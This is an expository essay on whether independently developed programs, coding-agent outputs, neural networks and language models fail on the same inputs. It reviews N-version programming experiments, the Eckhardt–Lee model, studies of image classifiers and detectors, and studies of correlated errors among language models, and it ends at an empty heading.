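Engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, two independent versions would both fail on one in a million. A majority vote among three versions fails when any two of them fail. There are three possible pairs, so the vote would fail on about three inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single version.

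*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that some supporters of multi-version programming argued that each version would need less testing, and that one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing two versions by comparing their answers and counting them as correct whenever they agreed, which cannot reveal a shared mistake. Industry was already using pairs of programs. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. Swedish State Railways turned its signals around Gothenburg red when two programs gave different results.

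### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a given circle, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random inputs and compared each version's 241 yes-or-no outputs with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

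Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so habits picked up at one university can't be the whole explanation. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures.

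Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17. In their later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson give a rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001. An engineer who multiplied the probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

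### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that the students had not really done N-version programming, because they had worked without a prescribed method. The critics saw N-version programming as a disciplined process with its own rules for specifications, communication and testing. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, and that their programs were better than those in the critics' own experiments. In one of those experiments, single versions had failed on 27 percent of the inputs. Knight and Leveson conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because that experiment may have used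 deliberately difficult inputs.

The critics also cited a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams used six programming languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a voter compares only outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, could make two versions fail on the same input. The Los Angeles papers reported no failure rates, so nobody could check whether those versions failed independently. The experiment's specification was also 64 pages long, compared with 6 for the launch program, and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

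Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. If two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the third version is there to keep the system working. An alarm may be enough for a railway that can turn its signals red, but an aircraft in flight needs an answer. The objection makes little difference to the launch program, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. When Knight and Leveson's group repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 outputs, the results did not change.

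The strongest part of the reply is a replication, a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, later described in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*. One of the critics took part, the development method was close to the one used in Los Angeles, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter process leads to fewer shared mistakes. Showing this would require a controlled comparison of development methods on the same problem, and Knight and Leveson knew of none.

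### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification. Let d(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. An easy input has a d(x) near 0, and an input on which half the programs fail has a d(x) of 0.5.

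If a customer picks two programs at random from this population, the chance that both fail on a particular input x is d(x) · d(x). At this step the two programs really are independent, because the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. To get the probability of a joint failure in use, we have to average over the inputs X that the system meets:

Pr(both fail) = E[d(X)²] = (E[d(X)])² + Var(d(X))

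The first term on the right is the product that supporters of N-version programming had hoped for. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. So if some of these inputs are harder than others, two versions will, on average, fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, with d = 0.1, and that no program fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version has a 10 percent chance of failing too, instead of 0.1 percent.

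When each version fails on a hard input with probability d = 0.1, a majority vote among three versions fails on it with probability 3d² − 2d³ = 0.028. Over all inputs, the vote fails with probability 0.00028, less than a third of the rate for one version but nearly a hundred times the rate if versions failed independently. Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If d is 0.6, for example, a vote among three versions fails with probability 0.648, and adding more versions raises this further.

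The formula gives an average over all the pairs that a customer might pick, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. It also doesn't explain what makes an input hard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the failures often came from mistakes in geometry. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but angles of 0.0005 and 0.0009 radians both have a cosine of 1.000000 to six decimal places, so a comparison with limited precision treats them as equal. Other students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

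### Forcing the versions to differ

If programmers using the same methods find the same inputs hard, a project could require its teams to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, d_A(x) and d_B(x), and the variance becomes a covariance:

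Pr(both fail) = E[d_A(X)] · E[d_B(X)] + Cov(d_A(X), d_B(X))

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, again with d = 0.1. If the two hard sets are the same, the joint failure rate is one in 10,000. If they do not overlap, the rate is zero. The joint failure rate equals the rate under independence when 1 percent of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. Most engineers would probably call a pair with 10 percent overlap very diverse, but its joint failures are still ten times as frequent as they would be under independence.

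The model is also of limited use for choosing methods. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute diversity for certain systems that work as long as any one version does, such as two shutdown programs that can each stop a reactor. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule whose conditions anyone can verify in practice.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The Impact of Diversity upon Common Mode Failures* starts from a model in which a component's failure probability varies with its surroundings. If two relays share a hot cabinet, the heat makes both more likely to fail, just as a hard input makes two programs more likely to fail.

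An engineer who thinks that two particular versions fail independently, or fail together even less often than independence predicts, still has to show it. Suppose each version fails on one demand in 10,000 and the engineer claims a joint failure rate of one in 100 million. Confirming this by testing would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure, the same number as without any assumption of independence. This is why Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, hold that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) take a similar view in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*. They find clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability to some extent, but no agreement on how much and no easy way to assess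 a particular system.

### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming was rare because three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that researchers have started to experiment with many versions again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which ran 23 language models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, producing 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

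| Per million inputs | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | about 40 | 131 |
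| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting helped them less. It reduced the average number of failures by a factor of 3 for the agents and about 17 for the students. The excess of joint failures, 429 against 115, understates how dependent the agents' failures were, because it counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or fifteen. In 121 pairs of versions, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs combined versions from different agent systems or in different programming languages.

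One mistake in geometry caused most of the joint failures. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake reports that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This part was hard, but I don't think it was ambiguous.

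Changing the programming language did little to prevent this kind of mistake. Within each of the three languages, two or more versions failed together on 419 inputs. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures overall, so at least 399 caused them in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and 11,844 of them never failed. They present this as a benefit of voting, but 27 of the 48 single versions never failed either. The 10,296 groups that contain at least two of these 27 versions always have a correct majority. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 (about 22 percent) never failed. A developer who picks at random has a 56 percent chance of a failure-free result with one version and a 68 percent chance with three.

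The fall in average failures from 387 to 131 needs a similar correction. The worst version caused more than half of all single-version failures, and the others almost always outvoted it. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each, which is not far above 131. Most of the fall therefore came from outvoting one unusually bad program, and voting gave poor protection against the mistake that many programs shared.

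The experiment covers a single specification, which was published in 1986 and may well be in the models' training data. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program per combination, and they expect the exact counts to change if someone repeats the experiment.

### Measuring independence in generated code

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a more general method in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs.

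If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average if they fail independently. The score Z is the observed number of shared failures minus this average, divided by the standard deviation. For example, two programs that each fail 2 of 10 tests should share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, Z is 3.

The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Part of this rise comes from the larger number of tests. There were about 20 edge cases per problem and 10 ordinary tests, and two programs with identical failures always score √(T − 1) on T tests.

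Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation that their baseline treats all tests as equally difficult. This hardly matters for someone who wants to use voting. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, versions fail together because some inputs are more difficult than others, so a useful measure should include the effect of those differences.

The study compared the gain in reliability from voting with the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. For example, if voting raises reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and independent failures would have raised it to 0.93, voting has achieved 0.4 of the possible gain. In the study, the figure was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. It was only 0.27 for groups of three from a single model, so mixing models helps. Mixing languages helps a little, and mixing prompts hardly at all. These results cover the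 code that models write, not their direct answers to questions or diversity among trained networks.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. A voter can still benefit from such differences, since it needs only a correct majority on each input. But the differences poorly predict how the programs will fail on new inputs, where a shared misconception may affect all of them.

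No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached a reliability of 0.98 alone, and the best pair of models reached 0.97. In Ron and colleagues' study, voting among the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests would also have been no more reliable than using any one of them, because none failed on any of the million inputs.

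This is hard to know beforehand. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, and even one that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes them about one time in eight. Voting is therefore most useful to developers who cannot test enough to find their best version, but they are also the least able to check whether their versions fail together.

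## How much does diversity among neural networks help?

Diversity among neural networks prevents some errors, but far fewer than it would if the networks failed independently. Networks trained on the same images tend to fail on the same inputs, even when their architectures differ. The largest gain described below came from pairing two networks trained on separately collected data and with different objectives.

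Producing a second network is cheaper than hiring a second team of programmers. In *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) point out that extra versions of a learned component require only computation, so a system could run hundreds of them. They assess the benefit with mathematical models. In practice, the benefit depends on how often the networks make errors at the same time.

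### Ways to make networks differ

Developers can vary almost anything that shapes a network's behaviour, but each kind of variation leaves some causes of joint error in place.

| What differs | Example | Causes of joint error that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Two training runs with different random starting values | Missing or mislabelled images, the objective, the architecture, the sensor |
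| Training data | Each network gets half of one image collection | Categories missing from the whole collection, annotators' habits, the objective, the sensor |
| Architecture | Networks with different kinds of layers | Missing or mislabelled images, the objective, the sensor |
| Training objective | One network learns labels, another learns to match pictures with captions | Situations absent from both networks' data, the sensor |
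| Input sensor | A camera and a lidar | Weather that affects both, situations nobody recorded, shared labelling rules |

None of these changes corrects a mistake in how the task is defined. For example, if the labelling rules leave out people on scooters, every network will learn to ignore them.

Different sensors can also fail on the same obstacle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), tested a self-driving golf cart whose lidar was meant to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the test room, the lidar sometimes missed such an obstacle or misjudged its distance.

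A system can also give one network two different inputs, such as images from two cameras. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) models the benefit of using different networks and different inputs with two numbers. α is the share of the better network's errors that the other network also makes, and β is the probability that a network errs on the second image if it erred on the first. If each network has an error rate of 0.2, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, two networks both err on one image with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and one network errs on both of two images with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If each of the two networks gets its own image, Machida's derivation gives a probability of about 0.055 that both err.

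In these figures, the system counts as successful whenever at least one answer is right. But when two answers conflict, the system may have no way to determine which one to use.

### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two networks each decide whether 1,000 test images contain a pedestrian.

| | Network B right | Network B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network A right | 780 | 120 |
| Network A wrong | 20 | 80 |

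Network A errs on 10 percent of the images and network B on 20 percent. Their joint failure rate is 80/1,000 = 0.08, compared with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if they failed independently. The error correlation compares the excess with the largest value it could have for networks with equal error rates:

φ = (0.08 − 0.02) / √(0.1 · 0.9 · 0.2 · 0.8) = 0.06/0.12 = 0.5

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which the networks are both right or both wrong, here 0.86. This share is misleading by itself, because two independent networks that are each 99 percent accurate would match on 98 percent of images. Error consistency therefore subtracts the share expected by chance, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74:

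κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

A κ of 0 means that the networks agree no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Two networks can have a moderate κ even when one repeats most of the other's errors. In the example, B repeats 80 of A's 100 errors. Even if it repeated all 100, κ would reach only 0.62, because B also makes many errors that A does not.

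For a safety calculation, the joint failure rate is the most useful of the three, because voting cannot correct an error on an image that every network gets wrong. In *NV-DNN*, an early application of N-version programming to deep networks, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore counted the errors shared by all models separately from those made by only one.

### Experiments from 2019 to 2021

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) trained three kinds of classifier on handwritten digits: a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples. The neural network made the fewest errors, misreading 109 of 10,000 test images. The other two classifiers both misread 66 of those 109. So even with three quite different algorithms,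 at least one of the other two was right on only 43 of the network's errors.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks, all trained on ImageNet, on images deliberately unlike the training photographs. On 160 line drawings, the highest error consistency between any two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which are from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. If two networks with 10 percent error rates had this consistency, both would fail on about 8.1 percent of images, so the second could correct less than a fifth of the first one's errors.

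The networks' errors differed far more from people's than from each other's. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency was 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. An attentive human supervisor may therefore be a more diverse second channel than another network, at least on unusual images like these.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested which differences in training matter most. They paired a ResNet-50 that labelled 76.5 percent of ImageNet test images correctly with dozens of other models of similar accuracy, and combined each pair's scores into one answer. The table shows six of the pairs. The joint error rate can be calculated from the other columns by adding the two models' error rates, subtracting the share of images on which only one model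 was right, and halving the result.

| Second model | Its accuracy | Only one model right | Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with new starting weights | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19% | 77.3% |
| Inception-V3, a different architecture | 77.4% | 12.7% | 17% | 79.5% |
| SimCLR, a different objective on the same images | 75.6% | 12.8% | 18% | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16, trained on a larger ImageNet collection | 77.9% | 12.5% | 17% | 79.7% |
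| CLIP-S, trained on separately collected images and captions | 75.7% | 16.9% | 15% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, trained on another such collection and used without ImageNet training | 75.5% | 23.0% | 13% | 83.4% |

Retraining with new starting weights removed only about 3 percent of the first network's errors, whereas adding ALIGN removed about 29 percent. The two groups of models also had different strengths, with CLIP-S doing better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects.

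The error correlation falls from about 0.76 for the retrained ResNet-50 to about 0.37 for ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors as increasingly uncorrelated, but "less correlated" would be more accurate. If the errors in the pair with ALIGN were independent, both models would be wrong on about 6 percent of images instead of 13.

ALIGN differs from ResNet-50 in data, objective and architecture, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. But a larger dataset alone was not enough, since ViT-S/16 helped only about as much as a new architecture did.

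### Detectors in a simulated town

Later work has moved from labelling single objects to finding all the objects in a street scene. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they calculated coverage, which is roughly the share of objects that at least one of the two detectors handled correctly, counting false alarms as errors.

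The results broadly confirm the earlier findings. Pairs from the YOLO family had coverages of 0.845 to 0.855, while the highest coverage, 0.929, came from two unrelated detectors, FCOS and SSD. Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs with different architectures cover more errors. But SSD and YOLOv5n had the lowest coverage, 0.842, despite their different designs.

Pairing detectors may also help less when they share a component. FCOS and RetinaNet both use a ResNet-50 to extract image features. Of the six detectors paired with FCOS, RetinaNet gave the lowest coverage, 0.913, although it had the best individual score that Nagao and Machida report. The difference is small (the other five pairs ranged from 0.917 to 0.929), and it comes from one simulated town.

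Many developers adapt one pretrained model for several tasks or products. The resulting networks share learned features as well as a design. Fine-tuning can change those features, but the networks are all likely to have trouble with distinctions the base model never learned. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues do not establish how large this effect is, because they compared every model with one ResNet-50 rather than with another model adapted from the same base. Until developers measure the effect in their own networks, they have little reason to expect more diversity than two separate training runs provide, which was very little in that study.

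### Why attacks carry over from one network to another

An adversarial image made to fool one network often also fools another that the attacker has never seen. A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels (from 0 to 1) by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score for "pedestrian". If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.02.

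Suppose a second classifier's weights are the same size as the first one's and have the same sign at 75 percent of the pixels. The attack lowers the second score at 7,500 pixels and raises it at 2,500, so the score still falls by 1. If only half the signs matched, the effects would cancel and the attack would fail. Deep networks are more complicated, but for very small changes to an image they often behave roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels.

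Networks trained on similar images may respond in similar ways. If the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs help to predict the label, several networks will probably learn them, and an attacker who alters those patterns can fool all of those networks. However, Nakkiran's alterations fooled one network and left others unaffected, so an attack that works on one network does not necessarily work on others.

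A majority vote among three networks gives weaker protection against an attacker than requiring all three to agree. Suppose an attacker has altered an image so that the first network mislabels it, and each of the other two independently gives it the same wrong label with probability 0.4. Under majority voting, the attacker needs only one more vote, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the system acted only when all three networks agreed, the probability would be 0.4² = 0.16. An attacker with copies of all three networks could do better still by altering the image to lower their combined score.

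*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes weighting each network's vote by its confidence, its reliability and the safety consequences of its errors, and concludes that such systems remain valuable under attack. A demanding test would target the weighted result itself, because an attacker can try to raise the networks' confidence in a wrong answer as well as the number of networks that choose it.

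### When a vote does worse than its best member

When three networks vote on a yes-or-no question, the result differs from the best network's answer only when the other two both disagree with it. The vote therefore helps if those two are right more often than wrong in such cases. Suppose the best network errs on 10 of 1,000 images, and the other two are both right on 4 of those 10. The vote corrects those 4 errors. But if the other two are both wrong on 20 images that the best network gets right, the vote adds 20 errors, for a total of 26.

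Machida derived a condition of this kind after finding that a majority vote among three classifiers did not always beat the best one. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the same when they combined scores instead of counting votes. Combining ResNet-50 with a model that was 90.2 percent accurate gave an accuracy of 89.0 percent. But a weak model can still help if it differs enough from the other model. A version of CLIP-S that was only 63 percent accurate raised ResNet-50's accuracy to about 78 percent when the two were combined.

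Nagao and Machida found both effects among their detectors. They scored each system by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed objects and false alarms. The best single detector scored 0.588, a vote among four scored 0.609, and a vote among five scored only 0.559. The fifth detector, SSD, was the weakest, scoring 0.427, but adding it also made the voting rule stricter. The system kept a detection if at least half of the detectors reported it, so it needed two votes out of four but three out of five. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the fall was due to SSD's poor accuracy.

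Adding cameras lowered the score at every step. With one detector and up to five camera positions, the score fell from 0.522 to 0.374 under the same rule, even though coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903. Nagao and Machida compared every detection with the objects as seen from the centre camera, but objects appear in a slightly different place from a camera 60 centimetres to the side. This mismatch probably caused much of the fall, and a real system would have to correct it before comparing cameras.

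### Agreement and disagreement

When networks tend to fail on the same inputs, their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than engineers may assume. In the example of the 1,000 images, the two networks give the same answer on 860, and 80 of those answers are wrong. The error rate when they agree is therefore 9.3 percent, hardly better than the 10 percent of network A alone. If the networks failed independently, the rate would be 2.7 percent.

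*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes protecting AI systems with methods from distributed computing that let a group of computers reach the right result even when a limited number of them behave arbitrarily. It recommends diverse models, but it also describes the errors of ensemble members as independent, even when the members differ only in their starting weights. The results for the retrained ResNet-50 contradict this. A shared blind spot can make more members fail at once than these methods can tolerate.

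Disagreement is more informative, but the system needs a safe way to respond to it. The golf cart measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar, and two channels can't form a majority when they disagree. Its designers trusted the lidar and used the camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the cart sometimes classified an object at a safe distance as too close, and a single braking instruction then brought it to a complete stop. They suggested that the cart brake only after several such instructions in a row. This reduces false alarms but delays braking when the danger is real.

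Retraining can undo diversity that engineers have already measured. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to detect attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. These new errors made up nearly half of the retrained network's errors. If a camera network correctly handles cases that the lidar gets wrong, retraining the camera network could make it fail on those cases too, even as its average accuracy improves. The developers would have to measure the joint failures again after each update.

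### When an ensemble has reduced dangerous errors

In a small experiment, Doran and Reif (2020) found a clear reduction in wrong answers when the system could refuse to answer. For *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, they ran two networks on 10,000 handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if both networks gave it. They counted a wrong answer as dangerous and a disagreement as undecided.

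| Per 10,000 images | Wrong answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network alone | 42 | 0 |
| The same network with a fully connected one | 19 | 158 |
| The same network with a second convolutional one that uses a different number format | 21 | 46 |

The fully connected network, which links every unit to all units in the next layer, made 160 errors on its own. If it had failed independently of the convolutional network, both would have been wrong on less than one image in 10,000. They actually gave the same wrong answer on 19 images. Comparing their answers still removed more than half of the dangerous errors.

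The more similar pair did almost as well and left less than a third as many images undecided, because both of its networks were accurate. Training two networks on separate halves of the data brought no gain. When Doran and Reif added the two networks' scores, the pair reached 99.57 percent accuracy, compared with 99.58 percent for one network trained on all the data.

A single network can also leave an image undecided when the gap between its two highest scores is below a threshold. Doran and Reif tried this and found that it marginally reduced the number of wrong answers. Developers could measure what the second network contributes by setting the threshold so that the single network also leaves 46 images undecided, then comparing how many wrong answers remain with one network and with two.

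The benefit also requires every network to process every input. Bloomfield and colleagues built an ensemble in which a second network processed only the cases where the first had low confidence. They report significant benefits for detecting network attacks, but this arrangement can't correct a mistake that the first network makes with high confidence.

A letter-sorting machine can pass 158 undecided images in 10,000 to a person. At the same rate, a car that processes ten images a second would encounter an undecided image about every six seconds, and it could not brake for each one.

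## Do language models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and more accurate models tend to have more mistakes in common. A second model from another developer still catches some of the first one's errors, but far fewer than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

The measures used for image classifiers also work for language models when each answer can be marked right or wrong. Multiple-choice questions also show whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong option.

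### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study counted how often their answers matched on questions both got wrong.

On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33 percent. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

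Accuracy strongly predicted whether two models' wrong answers matched. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 74 percent of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company added 7 points, sharing an architecture added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5.

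Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 Helm questions (about 22 percent), and their wrong answers differed on only about four of them. A customer who bought both as independent checks would have gained almost nothing from the second. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

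### Correcting for accuracy and difficulty

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each and grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus answered 86.9 percent of the questions correctly, Gemini 90.5 percent and Sonnet 80.3 percent. At those accuracies, even if all three erred independently, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79 percent of questions and with Sonnet on about 71 percent, so the grouping is weak evidence about shared mistakes.

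Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a version of error consistency, the measure described earlier, that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, the agreement expected by chance is

c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The formula divides by k − 1 because two wrong models agree only if they pick the same wrong option. As before, κ = (o − c)/(1 − c), where o is the share of questions on which the models actually agree.

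Suppose two models are each 90 percent accurate on four-option questions and agree on 90 percent of them. Then c is 0.813 and κ is 0.46. Two models that are each 60 percent accurate have about the same κ if they agree on only 69 percent of the questions. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of its final choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. κ rose with accuracy on two collections of difficult questions. The trend therefore isn't just due to accurate models answering the same questions correctly.

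A harder objection is that capable models err mainly on hard questions, so their errors will overlap even if they share no misconceptions. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for programmers, and it can be large. If one question in five is hard, and two models each fail independently on half of the hard questions and on none of the others, their error correlation is 0.44. κ does not remove this effect, because c is calculated as if all questions were equally hard.

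Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Agreement on wrong answers is further evidence against that explanation. Difficulty can explain why two models both miss a question with ten options, but not why they choose the same wrong answer, unless that answer is especially tempting.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the possibility that models choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew wrong answers towards the same option. On average, pairs shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted. The correction is incomplete because it estimates how often both models will be wrong from their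 overall error rates, ignoring differences in difficulty between questions.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. To measure how similar two models' writing was, they compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts together, since a compression program saves more space on texts with similar patterns. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, pairs with less similar writing made fewer of the same mistakes on ten separate tests. The rank correlation between distance in writing and shared error was about −0.22, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Without the character correction, greater distance went with slightly more shared error, so the result depends heavily on that step. They leave open whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

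### Forecasting errors and the shared outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

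These correlations are hard to interpret because every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two programs answer with random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each program's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

r = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore show correlations about as high as those of the three language models. The correlations alone do not establish that the models share mistakes, though they do not prove that the mistakes are unrelated either, because the models' forecasts were far better than random. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

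### The effective number of voters

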